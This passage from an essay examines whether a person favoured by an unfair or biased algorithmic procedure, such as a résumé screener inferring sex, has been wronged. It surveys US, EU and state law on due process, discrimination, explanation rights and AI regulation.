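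Dissatisfaction does not prove that someone was wronged either. In Wang, Harper and Zhu's experiment, chance alone decided who passed, so those who passed and those who failed had read the same descriptions of the algorithm. Their ratings still differed by about a point. At least one group's ratings must therefore reflect something other than the procedure, and we have no reason to assume that this is true only of those who failed.

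This creates a difficulty for any theory that defines procedural justice as perceived fairness. Lee and colleagues use that definition, and Brockner and Wiesenfeld say that they study people's perceptions, not an objective standard of justice. The approach makes sense if the aim is to explain behaviour. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach point out that people are more likely to regard a government as legitimate, and to obey the law, if they think its procedures are fair. A government therefore has reason to care about these perceptions even when they are mistaken.

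However, the definition is a strange account of what the employer owes the candidate. It implies that the screener treats her fairly as long as she does not find out about it, and that an employee who told her the truth would make the procedure unfair.

A defender could say instead that a procedure is fair if people would think it fair knowing how it works but not how it will affect them. This deals with both secrecy and the influence of good results. It also makes experimental evidence important, because experiments could show what people think under roughly those conditions, and a defender who grounds justice in perception could not simply dismiss the findings. If nearly everyone accepted the screener's rule on those terms, the candidate would have no complaint on this theory. But the defender would still have to decide which facts people need to know and what to say to the minority who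 disagree, and a survey can't settle either question.

Lee and colleagues warn that developers who learn that transparency can lower the ratings people give a system may respond by telling people less. An employer has even less incentive to explain its procedure to the people it selects, since they rarely ask.

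## When the law treats the procedure itself as the injury

Courts have to decide complaints about unfair procedures, even procedures that most people would not mind. Some complainants cannot show that a fair procedure would have helped them. The rulings show how institutions have responded when someone is wronged without suffering a loss. They do not settle what people owe each other morally, since judges also have to consider what a claimant can prove and what a remedy would cost.

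### One dollar for an unfair suspension

In January 1974 a Chicago school principal saw a pupil, Jarius Piphus, outdoors with what looked and smelled like a marijuana cigarette. Piphus denied the charge, but the school suspended him for 20 days without a hearing. Another Chicago school had suspended Silas Brisco, a sixth-grader, for refusing to take off an earring. The principal thought earrings were a sign of gang membership, while Brisco called his a symbol of black pride. Both boys sued, and a lower court found that the schools had violated the US Constitution, which forbids states to deprive anyone of life, liberty or property "without due process of law".

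In *Carey v. Piphus* (1978), the US Supreme Court considered what schools would owe two boys suspended without a proper hearing if the suspensions were justified and a hearing would have changed nothing. An appeals court had said that the boys should still receive substantial damages. The Supreme Court limited them to nominal damages of at most one dollar, unless they could prove that the lack of a hearing had itself injured them, for example by causing distress.

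The Court awarded the dollar because the right to due process does not depend on the strength of a person's case, and because society needs officials to respect that right. It refused to award more because damages are meant to compensate for injuries, and it would not presume that every unfair procedure causes one. Some people feel no distress about a faulty procedure, and some don't know about the fault until they hire a lawyer. A suspended pupil's distress may also come from the suspension itself. In 2021 the Court held in *Uzuegbunam v. Preczewski* that a claim for nominal damages is enough to keep a lawsuit going after the violation has ended.

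*Carey* is therefore good evidence that the law recognizes a breach without a resulting loss. However, both boys had missed school, and the Court described due process as protection against mistaken or unjustified deprivations. If a principal lets a pupil off without a hearing because he likes the boy's parents, the pupil has lost nothing and has no claim. The candidate who got an interview is more like that pupil than like Piphus. Due process also binds only the government, so it would not apply to a private employer.

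### Weighing a safeguard against its cost

The Court had explained how to decide which procedures people are due in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, two years before *Carey*. George Eldridge lost his disability benefits after officials reviewed written evidence, and he could get a hearing only afterwards. The Court considered three factors:

1. what the person stands to lose,
2. the risk that the existing procedure will take it from him by mistake, and how far another safeguard would reduce that risk, and
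3. the government's interests, including the cost of the safeguard.

It decided that Eldridge was not entitled to an earlier hearing. The Court did not write its test as a formula, but the test resembles one:

(loss from a mistake) × (reduction in the chance of a mistake) > (cost of the safeguard).

Suppose losing benefits by mistake costs someone $8,000, and a hearing would reduce the chance from 5% to 3%. The hearing is then worth $160 to her on average, which justifies spending $100 on it but not $300. A hearing that never changed a decision would be worth nothing. Someone who thinks only effects matter could easily accept this test.

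*Mathews* and *Carey* are compatible because they apply at different stages. A court first weighs benefits and burdens to decide what procedure officials must follow. If they don't follow it, the person can recover a dollar even if the failure made no difference to her. *Carey* therefore protects her right to the procedure whatever the result in her case, though much of what that right requires was decided by weighing results.

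### Houston's secret teacher scores

From 2011, Houston's school district rated many of its teachers using EVAAS, a program that estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test scores. Its maker, SAS, kept the program's methods secret even from the district. The district aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court considered the teachers' complaint that they could not check their scores.

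The first two *Mathews* factors favoured the teachers. They could lose their jobs, and the risk of error was serious because the district did not audit the scores. It admitted that mistakes happened but would not correct them promptly, because correcting one score meant paying to recalculate all of them, which might change other teachers' scores. Even an expert witness with much better access to the program than any teacher could not reproduce the results. The judge, Stephen Smith, compared the teachers to two air traffic controllers dismissed for drug use after a laboratory had destroyed their urine samples. He accepted that SAS could keep its trade secrets, but said that if this secrecy was incompatible with due process, the remedy was to overturn the district's policy.

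Smith allowed this claim to go to trial but rejected the teachers' other claims, including that the scores were too unreliable to judge teachers rationally. A program can therefore be accurate enough to satisfy one part of the Constitution while its secrecy violates another. The case settled, and according to *Federal Suit Settlement*, a statement from the American Federation of Teachers, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers because of scores that they could not independently test or challenge.

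The teachers asked for a court order instead of damages, so a realistic threat to their jobs was enough. If the district had dismissed a teacher and her low score had later turned out to be correct, *Carey* would still have entitled her to a dollar. A teacher with a high score would have had no such claim, even if the score was a mistake. Smith mentioned a Tennessee case that held that teachers had no property right to performance bonuses, so due process did not protect even those who did not get one.

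Smith also quoted *Carey* to support the idea that due process exists partly to give people a feeling of fair treatment. In *Carey*, those words describe a point the school officials did not dispute. The Court then held that people denied this feeling receive no compensation for its absence unless they prove distress, so the passage gives only limited support to the view that fair procedures matter for their own sake.

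### A true generalization about women

Discrimination law offers the candidate more than due process does, because it also applies to private employers. Los Angeles's water and power department paid retired women and men the same monthly pension. Women lived longer on average, so the department required them to contribute 14.84% more than men. In *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court held that the higher contributions violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against discrimination at work.

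The department was right that women live longer on average, so its female employees as a group could expect to get their extra contributions back. But no individual woman could know that she would outlive the average man. The Court held that Title VII protects individuals and that even a true generalization about a group does not justify treating its members differently. It asked whether the department would have treated a person differently but for her sex.

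Read literally, this test also covers the candidate, whose score would have been lower if she had been a man. But the women in *Manhart* took home less pay than men on the same salary, so the Court did not have to decide whether an employer can discriminate against someone by favouring her. Although the women had proved a violation, the Court refused to order refunds of their past contributions, partly because sudden liabilities could have endangered pension funds.

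### The right to compete on equal terms

In some cases, a person can challenge unequal treatment in court without showing that equal treatment would have changed the outcome. Jacksonville, Florida, reserved 10% of its spending on city contracts for businesses owned by women or members of minorities. An association of building contractors objected, but did not show that any of its members would have won a contract under different rules. In *Northeastern Florida Chapter v. Jacksonville* (1993), the Supreme Court held that the association could sue anyway. The injury was being unable to compete on an equal footing, so the contractors needed only to be able and ready to bid.

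This comes close to treating an unfair procedure as an injury in itself, but the ruling concerned who may bring a case. In *Texas v. Lesage* (1999), the Court limited its effect on damages. François Lesage said that a university had rejected him because of his race. The Court held that he could not get damages if the university would have rejected him anyway. Someone facing a continuing policy could still ask a court to stop it.

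Under *Jacksonville*, a claimant need not prove that a fair contest would have had a different winner, but must have competed at a disadvantage. A man whose application went through the screener therefore has the same kind of injury as the contractors, but the candidate does not, because the unequal terms favoured her.

### How much harm an employee must show

In *Manhart* the employer had reduced women's pay, but an employee's loss is sometimes less obvious. The St. Louis police moved Sergeant Jatonya Muldrow out of a specialist unit and gave her job to a man. She kept her rank and pay, but lost regular weekday hours and the use of a car. Lower courts rejected her claim because they thought the harm was not significant. In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), the Supreme Court held that she needed to show only "some harm" to the terms or conditions of her employment.

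Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the result but objected to requiring separate proof of harm, because he considered the discrimination itself a harm. His position is the closest these cases come to the view that someone can be wronged without losing anything else. If the other justices had adopted his position, a woman moved to a better job because of her sex might have had a claim. The majority instead understood discriminating against someone to mean treating her worse.

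Appeals courts soon applied the lower threshold to other kinds of decision. In *Peifer v. Board of Probation and Parole* (2024), one court applied it to an employer's refusal to give a pregnant parole agent lighter duties. In *Milczak v. General Motors* (2024), another extended it to age discrimination. Both employees said their employers had treated them worse, so neither case supports a claim by someone who gained from a decision.

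*Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) makes it easier for the candidate's rival to sue. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, said her employer had passed her over for a promotion and then demoted her because of her sexual orientation. Some courts had required members of majority groups to produce extra evidence that their employer was unusual in discriminating against the majority. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this requirement. Most recent language models favour women in résumé experiments. After *Ames*, a man can challenge a screener that does this under the same standard as a woman challenging one that favours men. He still has to show that he lost the interview because of his sex, which may be difficult if the preference is hidden in the software.

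### Rules about the decision itself

In 1991, Congress made two changes to Title VII that focus more closely on how employers decide. Under the first, an employee proves a violation by showing that sex was a motivating factor in a decision, even if other factors also played a part. If the employer shows that it would have made the same decision anyway, the court can still declare that it broke the law, order it to stop and make it pay legal fees. But the court cannot award damages or order the employer to hire anyone. As in *Carey*, the law recognizes the breach without compensating for a loss that the breach did not cause.

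The second change forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or use different pass marks, because of race or sex. An employer could not add 10 points for one group, as the examiners did in the earlier example, even to correct an average difference between the groups. As worded, the ban applies even if no one loses a job because of the adjustment. It is less clear whether a résumé screener's score counts as a test result, or whether a preference that software has learned counts as an adjustment. Anyone who sues must also be a "person aggrieved", and an applicant who gained from the adjustment would find that hard to show.

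American law has also allowed employers to consider sex openly in some cases. In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), a California county promoted Diane Joyce, who had scored 73 in an interview, over Paul Johnson, who had scored 75. The county had an affirmative action plan that let it consider sex as one factor because women held none of its skilled craft jobs. The Supreme Court upheld the decision. Joyce's advantage may have been no larger than the one the screener gave, but unlike the screener's employer, the county had adopted a policy and could defend it.

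### When accuracy justifies using sex

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted an accuracy defence like the one that failed in *Manhart*. A judge had considered a COMPAS risk score when sentencing Eric Loomis, who argued that the program's use of sex violated due process. The court replied that including sex made the scores more accurate, and that this served defendants as well as the justice system. It added that Loomis had not shown the judge relied on his sex.

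The two sides disagreed about whether COMPAS counted sex as a risk factor or only compared each man's score with those of other men. Because the program was a trade secret, the court approved the use of sex without settling this. Loomis also argued under due process rather than equal protection, the usual basis for a constitutional complaint about sex discrimination. The ruling therefore supports sex-aware scores less firmly than it may seem to. Such scores can prevent courts from overestimating women's risk, but they can also count against men like Loomis.

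The European Union's highest court reached a different result for insurance in *Test-Achats* (2011). An EU directive required insurers to charge women and men the same, but let countries make an exception if accurate statistics showed that sex affected the risk. Young women, for example, often paid less for car insurance because they had fewer serious accidents. The court did not dispute the statistics, but it struck down the exception, effective December 2012, because an exception with no time limit worked against the directive's aim of equal treatment.

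The ruling raised the price of insurance for many young women, who had benefited when insurers departed from a rule about how prices may be set. The court enforced the rule without asking whether these women objected to paying less. But because the court relied on the directive's stated aim, the case does not show that European law forbids every use of sex as an accurate predictor.

These rulings restrict the use of sex more in setting pension contributions and insurance premiums than in assessing offenders. This is surprising if institutions must treat people more carefully when more is at stake, since Loomis was facing prison.

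### European rights to an explanation

Most laws on explanations apply only when a decision goes against someone. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, is an exception. It restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, whether good or bad. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) explains that people subject to such decisions can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved.

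In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the EU's highest court held that an automated score can count as a decision if it plays a determining role in what follows. If a recruiter interviews only people whom the screener ranks highly, the candidate can therefore argue that the screener made the decision, even if the employer says the recruiter did. In 2025 the court ruled in the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* case that companies must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied to a person's data. A truthful explanation would have to mention that the screener had inferred the candidate's sex.

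These rights may change because the EU has proposed amendments to the GDPR. In July, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) noted that the amendments still had to go through the legislative process. usd's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that lawmakers expect to agree on the remaining proposals in the first half of 2027.

*Article 86* of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, gives people a separate right to ask whoever used a high-risk AI system to explain its role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The decision must affect them significantly in a way "they consider to have an adverse impact" on their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

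The candidate could argue that she meets this condition even though relying on her sex got her an interview. The adverse impact can be on her rights, and EU law treats freedom from sex discrimination as a fundamental right. The phrase "they consider" helps her, because it refers to her own view of the impact. AlgoSoc suggests that the condition is only meant to spare organizations from explaining systems with insignificant effects, such as those that index documents. A court that took this view could still accept her argument, since choosing whom to interview matters much more than indexing documents.

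Timing creates another problem. According to the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, Article 86 began to apply on 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. But the EU postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems used in areas such as hiring until 2 December 2027, including the rules for classifying a system as high-risk and an employer's duty to tell applicants that it is using one. In late 2026, the candidate therefore has a right that depends on classification rules that do not yet apply, and the Act does not yet require anyone to tell her that the employer is using such a system.

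The same amendments make it easier to test for reliance on sensitive traits. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lets developers and users of AI systems process data such as race when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, provided they protect the data and delete it afterwards. EU lawmakers accept that an organization may need to know people's race to find out whether its software relies on it.

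### Breaches that help the person

The GDPR's rights about decisions are of little use to the tenant, because a paragraph on boiler repairs is not a decision with significant effects. Its restrictions on processing data that reveals racial or ethnic origin might help her more. They apply whether the processing helps or harms the person. In 2022 the EU's highest court held that similar protection for sexual orientation covers information that reveals it indirectly, such as the name of someone's spouse. It is less clear whether a guess that the tenant grew up abroad reveals her ethnic origin, or whether a passing inference inside a language model counts as processing such data.

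Even if the chatbot's developer broke the law, the tenant might not get compensation. Austria's postal service used an algorithm to infer people's political sympathies from social and demographic data. One man was upset to learn that it had linked him to a particular party. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the EU's highest court held that a breach of the GDPR does not by itself entitle anyone to compensation. A claimant must show damage, but the damage need not be serious. The tenant could perhaps claim for distress if she learned about the guess and minded it, but not if she was grateful.

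The US Supreme Court also requires a concrete injury in federal lawsuits for damages. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The Court held that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to businesses could sue over the inaccurate files. The others had the same false and damaging label in their files, but nobody outside the company had seen it. A legislature can therefore create a right to an accurate file, but not everyone whose right is violated can sue in federal court.

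### Notice before a decision and reasons afterwards

American law often protects successful applicants before a decision but not after it. A lender that refuses credit must give its specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. An employer that plans to reject someone because of a background report must first give her a copy. Neither rule covers a person who gets the loan or the job. But the employer needs an applicant's written permission before it orders the report, when nobody knows yet whether the report will help her.

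Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to notify people when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, whatever the result. Regulations that California adopted in 2025 go further by letting people ask a business, from January 2027, how an automated system used their data in a significant decision, even one in their favour. However, the California regulations cover only systems that replace or largely replace human decision-makers, so an employer whose recruiter properly reviews each application may not have to answer.

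Colorado's first AI law, passed in 2024, did less for people who benefit from automated decisions. It defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful treatment or impact that "disfavors" someone, and required businesses to give reasons only for adverse decisions. It never took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) reports that the governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026. The new law applies when automated tools "materially influence" consequential decisions. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by x.AI delays it.

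According to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), the new law drops the old one's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* says the new law concentrates on transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review. Colorado has therefore kept several procedural duties but not the general duty concerning discrimination. How much applicants learn will depend partly on rules that clarify the disclosure requirements. Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* notes that the attorney general must adopt these rules by the day the law takes effect.

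### Where a breach is enough

What a claimant must prove depends largely on what she wants from the court.

| What the claimant wants | What she has to show |
|---|---|
| One dollar for a denial of due process | The government took something from her without the required procedure, even if the result was right |
| An order to stop an unfair procedure | A realistic threat of loss, or having to compete on unequal terms |
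| A declaration that an employer broke Title VII | Sex was a motivating factor in a decision against her, even if it did not change the result |
| Compensation | An actual loss or distress, which may be small |
| An explanation under the GDPR | A mainly automated decision that affected her significantly, for better or worse |

In the first three rows, the law treats some breaches as violations even if a fair procedure would have led to the same result. But in each row the claimant lost something, competed at a disadvantage or faced the threat of a loss. These cases support the idea that a correct result does not excuse an unfair procedure, but give much less support to the idea that a person can complain about an unfair procedure that worked in her favour.

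People who are happy with a decision seldom sue over it, but regulators can act without a claimant. A European data protection authority, for example, can fine a company for unlawfully inferring its users' ethnic origin even if the inference gave every user a better answer.
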